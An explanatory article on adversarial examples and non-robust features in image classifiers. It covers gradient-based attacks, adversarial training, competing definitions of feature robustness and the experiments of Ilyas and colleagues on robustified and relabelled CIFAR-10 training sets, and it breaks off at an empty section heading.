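# Non-robust features in image classifiers and gradient regularisation as a remedy

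## How does an image classifier turn pixels into a decision?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "cat". In research on robustness, it is nearly always a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training on labelled images sets the adjustable numbers in these steps, called parameters. The network can label ordinary test images very accurately and still return a different label when someone alters the pixels by an amount too small to see.

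Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace much of this fragility to what training rewards. Training rewards only correct labels, so it does not favour ears or a tail over any other pattern that predicts "dog" equally well, including patterns no person would notice. A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label on ordinary images but that a small change can make point to another class. A robust feature still predicts the label after any small allowed change. One proposed remedy is a gradient penalty, a term in the training loss that penalises the network when its output is highly sensitive to small pixel changes. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, propose a version that smooths a probability density computed from the classifier's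 scores.

### From pixels to a loss

The network receives an image as a list of numbers, written $x$. For example, a handwritten digit from MNIST, an old and small benchmark, is a 28 by 28 grid of grey values, or 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The network turns $x$ into one raw score per class, called a logit and written $z_i$ for class $i$. Its decision is the class with the largest logit.

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

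$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a two-class network gives a photograph a dog logit of 2 and a cat logit of 0. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$, the probability of "dog" is 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88, and that of "cat" is about 0.12. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, $-\log p_y$. The loss is 0.13 if the photograph shows a dog and 2.13 if it shows a cat. Over many passes through the labelled images, training adjusts the parameters in whatever direction lowers the average loss.

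Adding 10 to both logits does not change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels in the fraction. The logits' common level is therefore lost when they are converted to probabilities. Multiplying both logits by 5 leaves the decision the same but raises the probability of "dog" to 0.99995. These probabilities measure how likely each label is given the image, not how likely the image itself is.

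### Logit gradients and loss gradients

An input gradient is the derivative of a model output with respect to the pixels. It has one number per pixel, the rate at which the output would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, which training already uses to find the parameter gradients, computes all these numbers in one pass.

The name covers two different quantities. A logit gradient, $\nabla_x z_i$, describes how one class score responds to the pixels. A loss gradient describes how the training loss responds. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the loss gradient for cross-entropy as a weighted sum of logit gradients. Collecting terms gives the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities, minus the logit gradient of the correct class:

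$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \Big(\sum_j p_j\,\nabla_x z_j\Big) - \nabla_x z_y$$

Suppose that for one pixel of the dog photograph the derivative of the dog logit is 3 and that of the cat logit is −1. The probability-weighted average is 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × (−1), or 2.52. Subtracting 3 gives a loss derivative of about −0.48, so brightening the pixel lowers the loss. If the logits were 10 and 0, with the same two derivatives, the dog logit gradient would still be 3, but the loss gradient would be only about −0.0002. A tiny loss gradient can therefore mean either that the pixel hardly affects the network's output or just that the network is very confident. The logit gradient avoids this ambiguity, but it can be large even for a pixel that raises both logits equally and so changes no probability.

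Papers differ in whether they use the gradient of a logit or of the loss. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, take the gradient of the predicted class's logit and then check that their results also hold for the loss. Most common attacks on classifiers follow the loss gradient.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They started with a correctly classified image and searched for the smallest change to its pixels that made the network output a chosen wrong label. They found a change that was hard to see for every network and image they tried. In one set of altered photographs, the network labelled every image "ostrich", although a person would see a variety of subjects.

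The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation of why small changes to pixels can change a classifier's decision. If a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of average size 0.05, then moving each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score adds only 0.005 per pixel on average. The total increase is 3.9, which is enough to overturn a lead of 2. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable to the same effect.

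Strictly, an adversarial example should leave a human observer's answer unchanged. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) includes this condition in its definition. Researchers can't ask a person about every altered image in an experiment, so they instead limit its distance from the original to a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. An altered image counts as adversarial if the classifier misclassifies it, it lies within $\epsilon$ of the original, and its pixel values are still valid.

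Two norms are commonly used to measure the distance between images. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. If every pixel of an MNIST digit changes by 0.3, the $L_\infty$ norm is 0.3 and the $L_2$ norm is 0.3 × √784, or 8.4. If one pixel goes from black to white and the rest don't change, both norms are 1. A limit on the $L_\infty$ norm therefore allows a faint change to every pixel, while a limit on the $L_2$ norm also allows a strong change to a few pixels.

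Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why $L_\infty$ budgets often come as fractions of 255. Croce and Hein's tests show typical sizes. (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are photograph collections; more on them below.)

| Dataset | $L_\infty$ budget | $L_2$ budget |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | none tested |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 3 |

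Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget. A robust accuracy figure means little unless the norm, the budget and the attack are given with it.

### Attacks, and training against them

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It computes the loss gradient and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

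$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, this made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. But the method is built for speed, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that it is not designed to find the smallest change that would work.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times at a smaller size. If a step takes the image outside the budget, PGD moves it back inside. It often starts from a random point within the budget. "PGD-20" means PGD with twenty steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and so conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would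 do much better.

PGD can still badly overestimate a classifier's robustness. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 classifier whose logits were so large that the loss gradient rounded to zero on almost every pixel, so a gradient attack couldn't tell how to change those pixels. Researchers call such false robustness gradient masking. Even an improved PGD on the cross-entropy loss left 79.67% of the test images correctly classified, although the true robust accuracy was at most 40.22%.

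That second figure comes from AutoAttack, a now-standard test suite that Croce and Hein proposed. It combines four attacks. Two are PGD variants that set their own step size, one of which uses a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Across 49 published defences, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because another attack might succeed where these four fail.

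Adversarial training turns the attack into part of the lesson. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $S$ for the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner part searches for the perturbation that increases the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates the network on the altered images with their original labels. This makes the network much more resistant to attack but doesn't solve the problem. When Croce and Hein tested the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues at a budget of 8/255, it labelled 87.14% of the unaltered images correctly and 44.04% under attack.

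### The image collections

Six datasets carry most of the evidence on non-robust features and gradient penalties.

- CIFAR-10 is a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes.
- CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photograph in a hundred classes.
- ImageNet is a much larger photograph collection, and the usual task on it has 1,000 classes.
- BlockMNIST, which Shah and colleagues built, stacks an MNIST digit and a "null block", a square patch of lines that is the same for every class, in random order; the label depends only on whether the digit is 0 or 1.
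- CelebA-Hair asks whether the person in a celebrity photograph has blond hair; *Mind the GAP* (2024) counts only 1,387 men among its 24,267 blond training faces.
- Waterbirds pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds and asks for the type of bird; only 56 of its 1,113 training waterbirds appear on land.

The last two test for spurious features, which are patterns that correlate with the label in the training data but are not part of what it names, such as gender when the label is hair colour or a lake when the label is a duck. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three of the species labelled as waterbirds in Waterbirds are landbirds, which distorts accuracy on the rarer combinations of bird and background.

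### What it means to rely on a feature

A classifier relies on a feature if its output changes when the feature changes and the rest of the image stays fixed. The earlier photograph has a dog logit of 2 and a cat logit of 0. If painting over the dog's ear lowers the dog logit to 0.8, the classifier relies on the ear to some degree, even though its answer is still "dog". A second edit leaves the ear intact and removes a faint ripple in the fur, a texture only two or three brightness steps deep. The picture looks the same to a person as the original, but if the dog logit falls to −0.5, the classifier relies on the texture more than on the ear, and its answer changes to "cat".

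A network does not necessarily rely on a pattern that predicts the label. The ripple might occur in every dog photograph in the training set, and the network might still make no use of it. To find out, one has to change the pattern and see whether the prediction changes. Shah and colleagues ran this kind of test on BlockMNIST by setting every pixel of the null block to zero. Their trained networks' predictions stayed the same on almost every image, so the networks' decisions did not depend on the null block.

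Yang and colleagues measure a feature's importance in much the same way, as the logits on the intact image minus the logits on the image with the feature set to zero. It is difficult to hold everything else fixed, because a black patch where an ear used to be is itself a new pattern that may never have appeared in training. Shah and colleagues warn that a network may do worse on masked images because the images are unusual, not because the feature is missing. An input gradient avoids the black patch because it describes an infinitesimal change, but for the same reason it may not predict the effect of removing a whole ear.

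## What makes a feature robust or non-robust?

A dog's ears and a faint ripple in its fur may predict the label "dog" equally well, so accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't distinguish the two patterns. Ilyas and colleagues separate them by measuring how well each predicts the label, first on ordinary images and then after an attacker has changed every image in the most damaging way the perturbation budget allows. Their definitions cover two classes, with the label $y$ equal to +1 or −1, and extend easily to more.

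### Useful features and robustly useful features

In this framework a feature is any function $f$ that takes an image and returns a number. It could measure how furry the image looks, or it could be a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to a person. Each feature is shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, because otherwise multiplying it by ten would make it seem ten times more useful.

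A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign. If both classes are equally common, its average is the correlation between the feature and the label, so it can't exceed 1.

A feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

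Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes that the budget allows. The infimum is taken separately for each image and gives the feature's agreement with the label under the worst allowed change. A robust feature still agrees with the label on average under these worst-case changes.

A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero but is not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$. Its worst-case average is therefore negative, so an attacker can perturb inputs to make the feature indicate the wrong label on average.

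Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, describe a feature that is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, so its usefulness is 1. If the budget lets an attacker move the feature's value by at most 0.1, the worst-case average is still 0.9, and the feature is robust. If the attacker could move the value by 1.5, the worst-case average would be −0.5, and the same feature would be non-robust. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the budget. It also depends on the data, because usefulness and the worst-case average are both computed over a particular distribution of images, and a pattern that predicts the label in one collection may be useless in another.

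### Why ordinary training has no preference

Ilyas and colleagues' model classifier adds up its features, each with a weight $w_f$, plus a constant $b$, and returns the sign of the total. The simplest loss that rewards correct labels is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,y\cdot\Big(b+\sum_f w_f\, f(x)\Big)\Big]$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to $w_f$ is $-\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)]$, which is minus the feature's usefulness. Each training step therefore raises the weight in proportion to $\rho$, regardless of $\gamma$. Cross-entropy has a more complicated derivative, but it also depends only on the unaltered training images. If two features take the same values on those images, they have the same effect on the loss, whatever an attacker could do to one of them.

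Adversarial training changes this because it computes the loss after the attack. In a classifier with a single feature and a positive weight, the derivative becomes minus the worst-case average from the second definition, so training raises the weight of a robust feature and lowers that of a non-robust one.

### A distribution where accuracy and robustness conflict

The framework grew out of an artificial distribution that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) designed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* to allow exact calculations. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

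With $p = 0.95$, $d = 100$ and $\eta = 0.3$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 61.8% of the time. Averaging all 100 weak features keeps the mean at 0.3 times the label but cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

An attacker can now shift every feature by up to 0.6 in either direction. This moves the mean of each weak feature from 0.3 on the correct side to 0.3 on the wrong side, and their average is right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.4, or from −1 to −0.4, but keeps its sign, so it is still right 95% of the time. The last two columns of the table use the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, after rescaling each feature to variance 1.

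| Feature | Accuracy | Accuracy after the shift | Usefulness | Worst-case usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| One weak feature | 61.8% | 38.2% | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| Average of 100 weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The average is non-robust but slightly more useful than the strong feature, so ordinary training gives it more weight. The 0.6 shift needed to reverse the average is large compared with values of ±1, but it shrinks as the number of weak features grows. With 10,000 of them, a mean of 0.03 gives the same accuracy, and a shift of 0.06 is enough to reverse that mean.

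Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape the conflict on this distribution. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, and the attacker can shift each feature by $2\eta$ or more, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the upper bound on robust accuracy is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% ordinary accuracy, the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

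The factor of 19 arises because the attacker can make examples from opposite classes look the same. When the attacker shifts the weak features of an example with label +1 and a correct strong feature, it looks exactly like an unaltered example with label −1 and a wrong strong feature. No classifier can get both right. The first kind makes up 95% of attacked examples and the second makes up 5% of unaltered ones, so each percentage point of ordinary error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. More training data would not help, because the ambiguity is in the distribution itself.

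A second theorem covers training a standard kind of linear classifier when the weak features have a mean of at least $4/\sqrt{d}$ (0.4 when $d$ is 100) and $p$ is at most 0.975. Minimising the ordinary loss gives over 99% ordinary accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss gives an accuracy of $p$ with or without the attack.

To see whether real images behave similarly, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens in MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. A classifier trained the same way on only the well-correlated pixels was robust without adversarial training. As they added less correlated pixels, accuracy rose and robustness fell. The pattern fits the theory, though a linear classifier for two digits is much simpler than a deep network for photographs.

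### How general is the trade-off?

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) generalises the bound beyond normal distributions. The general version holds when the strong feature is sometimes wrong, $p$ is above one half, and an attacker can make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. Under these conditions, any classifier more accurate than the strong feature alone has lower robust accuracy than that feature. Liu also derives a bound of the same form for quantum classifiers.

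Liu's main identity is broader but weaker than it looks. It relates robust accuracy $\tilde A$ to ordinary accuracy $A$ and to $A^*$, the share of predictions that a perturbation leaves unchanged. Rearranged, it reads

$$\tilde A = A\,A^* + (1-A)(1-A^*)$$

The first term counts correct predictions that stay the same, and the second counts wrong predictions that change to correct ones. If a classifier is 80% accurate and keeps 70% of its predictions, the formula gives 56% plus 6%, or 62%. Liu states the identity for any number of classes, but the proof works only for two. With ten classes, a wrong answer that changes may become a different wrong answer. The proof also implicitly assumes that right and wrong predictions are equally likely to change. That may be reasonable for random noise, but an attacker has no reason to correct a mistake, so the extra 6% would disappear under attack.

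Adapting the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, Liu conjectures that if a feature is useful and non-robust, and a classifier is accurate, then the classifier's robust accuracy cannot exceed some function of its accuracy, the feature's usefulness and the feature's worst-case usefulness. This would be the most important result for image classifiers if it were proved, but the conjecture doesn't specify the function, and it needs a further condition. If the strong feature in the toy distribution always predicted the label correctly, the weak features would still be useful and non-robust, but a classifier could ignore them and be perfectly accurate and robust. Any such limit must therefore depend on how much the classifier relies on the non-robust feature, not just on whether the data contain one.

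*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that on a task built from normal distributions, adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data, except in a special case. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, instead prove an upper bound on the lost accuracy, measured by how far a robust classifier's decision boundary can lie from that of the most accurate classifier possible. This distance is at most of order $\epsilon$ or $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, depending on how regular the most accurate classifier's boundary is.

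This is consistent with the toy distribution. A bound on how far the boundary moves is reassuring when the budget is small compared with the gap between the classes. In the toy distribution, the budget of 0.6 equals the gap between the two class means of each weak feature. Moving a boundary even slightly can also change many labels if most of the data lie close to it.

These theorems don't establish how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose on photographs. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on MNIST when training images were scarce, but reduced it on the datasets they tried with the full training set. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares published robust models with ordinary ones, the gap in ordinary accuracy has narrowed over the years but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

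### Goh's objection to the definition

The formal definition also admits features that nobody had in mind. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked at features that are weighted sums of pixels, with weights $a$. For these, the worst-case usefulness splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \;-\; \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness. In the second, $\|a\|_*$ is the furthest a perturbation of unit size can move the weighted sum, and $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is that sum's standard deviation over the data. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, $\|a\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute weights. A feature is fragile if a small change to the pixels can move it far relative to its normal variation.

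Goh applied this to trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10, using the principal directions in which the images vary as features. The high-frequency directions were less robust but also less useful, and no single direction stood out as both useful and non-robust. He could, however, construct such features by adding up many fragile, weakly predictive directions, as in the toy distribution, or by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one.

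The troubling case is a mixture of a robust feature and noise, which can count as a useful, non-robust feature even though all its predictive power comes from the robust one. For example, the strong feature from the toy distribution has a usefulness of 0.9, and a worst-case usefulness of 0.8 if an attacker can shift each input by 0.1. We can mix it with a pixel that carries only random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. To do this, we rescale the noise to variance 1, add it to the strong feature and divide the sum by √2 to bring the variance back to 1. The mixture has a usefulness of 0.64, but the same attack moves the rescaled noise by 10 and reduces the mixture's worst-case usefulness to about −6.5.

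Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but reply that their experiments rule it out as an explanation of their results. In one experiment, they altered images slightly so that a network mistook each class for another, then relabelled the images to match the mistake. Engstrom and colleagues point out that an attack on a mixture would flip only the useless part. The predictive part would still show the original class, so a network trained on the relabelled images would learn to link that part with the wrong label. It would then fail on ordinary test images, but the networks in the experiment did well on them.

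The reply shows convincingly that mixtures can't account for everything the attacks changed. It doesn't show that networks use no mixtures, and it doesn't make the definition more precise. Goh calls a concise definition that excludes mixtures an open problem, and Ilyas and colleagues agree that it needs further work. Robust and non-robust features may also not be separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the non-robust features of networks rest on the same underlying patterns as the more robust ones.

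### A definition based on attributions

Yang and colleagues use the same two words for something else. Their definition starts from a trained network and from a feature's attribution, meaning how much the logits change when the feature is set to zero. A feature that many images share is robust if, for a randomly chosen class, its attribution hardly differs from one image to another:

$$c\big(f(x_{\text{feat}};\theta) - f(\tilde{x}_{\text{feat}};\theta)\big) \le h$$

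In this formula, $f(x_{\text{feat}};\theta)$ stands for the feature's attribution in one image, and $f(\tilde{x}_{\text{feat}};\theta)$ for its attribution where it appears in another form or another image. The function $c$ measures the size of the difference between the two, and $h$ is a small constant.

For example, suppose removing a dog's ear lowers the dog logit by 1.2 in one photograph and by 1.1 in a second. The difference is 0.1, so with $h = 0.5$ the ear is robust. If removing the ripple in the fur lowers the logit by 2.5 in the first photograph and by 0.2 in the second, the difference is 2.3, so the ripple is non-robust.

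This test does not use the label, so a pattern that lowers the correct logit by the same amount in every image counts as robust, which Yang and colleagues deliberately allow. The test also involves no attacker or perturbation budget, although they add that a robust feature's attribution should survive slight changes to the input. Most importantly, the result depends on the network's parameters $\theta$, so the same pattern may be robust for one network and non-robust for another. Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, can call a pattern non-robust before anyone has trained a network.

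The definition doesn't specify $c$ or $h$, so it is hard to apply strictly. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 5 changes none of its decisions but multiplies every difference in attribution by 5, so a feature could go from robust to non-robust unless $c$ corrects for scale. A pattern that the network ignores also counts as robust, because its attribution is zero everywhere. The null block in BlockMNIST would therefore be a robust feature of any network that ignores it. Yang and colleagues nevertheless treat the block as non-robust and want its attribution to be zero, so they rely partly on knowing which patterns ought to matter.

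### Where the two definitions disagree

A feature can be robust even if it is spurious, as a large background shows. Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, which are equally common, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the photographs. The background fills half of each image, with an average brightness of 0.6 for water and 0.4 for land. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 can move these averages by only about 0.03, which is far too little to make water as dark as land. The brightness of the background has a usefulness of 0.90 and a worst-case usefulness of about 0.59, so it is robust in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

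Under the attribution-based definition, the same background can be non-robust because its effect on the logit varies between images. Removing the water might lower the waterbird logit by 3 in a photograph where the bird is small and by 0.4 where the bird is large and clear. Yang and colleagues expect the effects of spurious features to vary in this way, and they count gender in CelebA-Hair and the background in Waterbirds among the patterns their penalty should suppress.

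| Pattern | Ilyas and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Faint texture in the fur | Non-robust, because a small change can reverse it | Non-robust if the network relies on it unevenly |
| Water that fills half the image | Robust, because small changes can't hide it | Non-robust if it matters more in some photographs than in others |
| Shape of the animal | Robust | Robust if the network uses it in the same way throughout |

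Uneven attribution isn't guaranteed, though. A network could add exactly 2 to the waterbird logit whenever it detects water, whatever the bird looks like. The attribution of "water" would then be the same in every image that contains it, so the feature would be robust on this definition too, even though the network would still mislabel many landbirds photographed over water. If we instead treat the feature as "the background, whatever it shows", its attribution differs between water and land, so it is non-robust. The definition doesn't determine which description of the feature is right.

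Evidence about one kind of non-robustness therefore can't replace evidence about the other. A network that withstands every attack within a budget of 8/255 may still classify images by their background, because changes that small can't turn a lake into a meadow. A network that has stopped using the background may still change its answer when someone alters a faint texture.

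## Do classifiers rely on non-robust features?

To show that a network relies on non-robust features, an experiment has to show both that the network is sensitive to the patterns an attack alters and that those patterns help predict the label on ordinary images. An attack that flips the network's answer with a small change to an image shows only the sensitivity. The network might have put weight on a quirk of its training images that doesn't help predict the label, and an attack could exploit that just as well.

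Ilyas and colleagues built altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set because they could not remove individual features from photographs. They trained new networks on these versions in the ordinary way and tested the networks on the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images.

### Filtering the training images through another network

The "robustified" set starts from a network that adversarial training has made robust, here with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. A network's last layer computes the logits as weighted sums of the numbers in the layer before it, called the penultimate-layer activations. Ilyas and colleagues treat these activations as the features the network uses, and write $F_C$ for the whole collection. They want a new distribution of images, $\hat D_R$, in which those features are as useful as before and all others are useless:

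$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat D_R}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] = \begin{cases}\mathbb{E}_{D}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] & \text{if } f \in F_C\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To approximate this, they take each training image $x$ and pick a second training image at random, whatever its label. They then adjust the second image's pixels until the robust network's activations, written $g$, nearly match those for $x$:

$$\min_{x_r}\; \lVert g(x_r) - g(x) \rVert_2$$

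This takes 1,000 gradient steps per image, and the result gets the label of $x$. Suppose $x$ shows a dog and the second image shows a truck. After the last step, the robust network's activations for the altered truck photograph are close to those for the dog, but any faint texture that the network ignores should still come from the truck. Other images labelled "dog" start from ships, cats or frogs, so these remaining textures don't predict the label. The method assumes that matching the activations doesn't change any other features, which is hard to verify because nobody has a list of them.

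As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure using activations from an ordinarily trained network, and called the result the non-robust set. Its images tend to look like the images they started from, so a person would see, for example, a truck labelled "dog". The researchers also made a version of each set that starts from random noise instead of a photograph.

| Training data | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, $L_2$ 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $L_2$ 0.5 |
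|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Robustified set, from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Non-robust set, from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified set produced a network that withstood many attacks, while the same training on the non-robust set produced one that withstood almost none. The two sets differed only in which network had supplied the activations. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the images did not merely encode the original network's parameters. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no single part of ordinary training, such as the architecture or the optimiser, makes a network vulnerable regardless of the data. They don't claim that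 the data alone are responsible, since some architectures might be unable to learn the non-robust features.

Training on the robustified set still gives much lower robust accuracy than adversarial training, at 48% against 82% for the smaller budget. Ilyas and colleagues traced part of this gap by attacking the same network on three sets of images. Its robust accuracy was 77.33% on the robustified images it had trained on, 62.49% on new robustified images and 48.27% on ordinary test images. Robust accuracy therefore fell by about 15 points on unfamiliar images, and by another 14 from robustified images to ordinary ones.

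Later work casts doubt on the 48% figure. Ilyas and colleagues had checked it with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a second attack, but both attacks rely on gradients. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, found that networks trained on the robustified set have vanishing input gradients, a form of gradient masking. When the budget was large enough, the networks failed against attacks that don't depend on those gradients.

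Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, rebuilt the sets and found that robust accuracy at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 was 61.6% after adversarial training and 2.0% after ordinary training on the robustified set. This is a much harder test, because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of 1.74. Crawford and colleagues attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the robustified images. To detect such features, they check whether an attack on one network also changes the average output of several others trained from different random starts. If robust and non-robust features are entangled, as *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* argues, some non-robust features should remain after robustification.

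The robustified set therefore shows that changing the data can make a network harder to attack, but it does not show that the procedure removed the non-robust features.

### Relabelling images to match an attack

Ilyas and colleagues' other experiment doesn't depend on measuring robust accuracy, so a weak attack can't inflate its result. They took an ordinarily trained network and a target class $t$ for each training image, then looked for the small change that made the network most confident in the target:

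$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \epsilon} L(x', t)$$

PGD altered each image towards a target class $t$ in 100 steps, within an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, and $t$ became the image's new label. A photo of a dog might be labelled "frog", although it still looked like a dog. A new network was then trained only on these apparently mislabelled images.

In one version the target was random, and in the other a fixed permutation moved every class to the next on the list, so all cats became "deer" and all dogs became "frog". Ilyas and colleagues also ran both versions with a budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect".

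| Training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed permutation | 43.7% | 64.4% |

These accuracies were measured on unmodified test images with their true labels. Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues report no robust accuracy for the relabelled sets. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, the networks scored 55% after training with random targets and 44% with the permutation, so the result isn't limited to the usual test images.

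The attack changed the first network's prediction, so that network relied on whatever the attack altered. A second network learned from the alterations and could recognise ordinary frogs, so the altered patterns also predict the label on ordinary images. If they had not predicted it, the second network would have learned them and misclassified ordinary images.

### Why the fixed permutation is the stricter test

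With random targets, a dog's visible shape doesn't predict its new label, because dogs are spread over all the classes. But an attack towards "frog" may also very slightly strengthen the image's robust frog features, perhaps by making it a little greener. The new network could learn from this faint signal, since no stronger robust feature predicts the label. The good test accuracy would then come partly from robust features.

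Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with their earlier cat-and-dog feature (1 for cats, −1 for dogs), which an attack can move by only 0.1. When labels are assigned at random, the feature's correlation with the label is zero. After an attack moves the feature by 0.1 towards each assigned label, the average product of feature and label is 0.1. Although this value is small, a network that learned to predict the label from this feature would classify every ordinary cat and dog correctly.

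If every cat instead gets the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat", the average product is −1 before the attack, and the attack can raise it only to −0.9. The robust feature still strongly indicates the wrong class, and a network that learned from it would get every ordinary test image wrong. Under a fixed permutation, robust features can therefore only lower the score on the true labels.

The permutation also shows which signal a network followed. On CIFAR-10, the network gave the true label for 43.7% of the ordinary test images and the shifted label for 16.2%. As a check, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training set by attacking a robust network instead. Small changes can't alter a robust network's features much, so the new images should have contained little non-robust signal. The network trained on them gave the true label only 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the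 time, because it had learned to match the visible shapes to the shifted labels.

### Testing for leaked robust features

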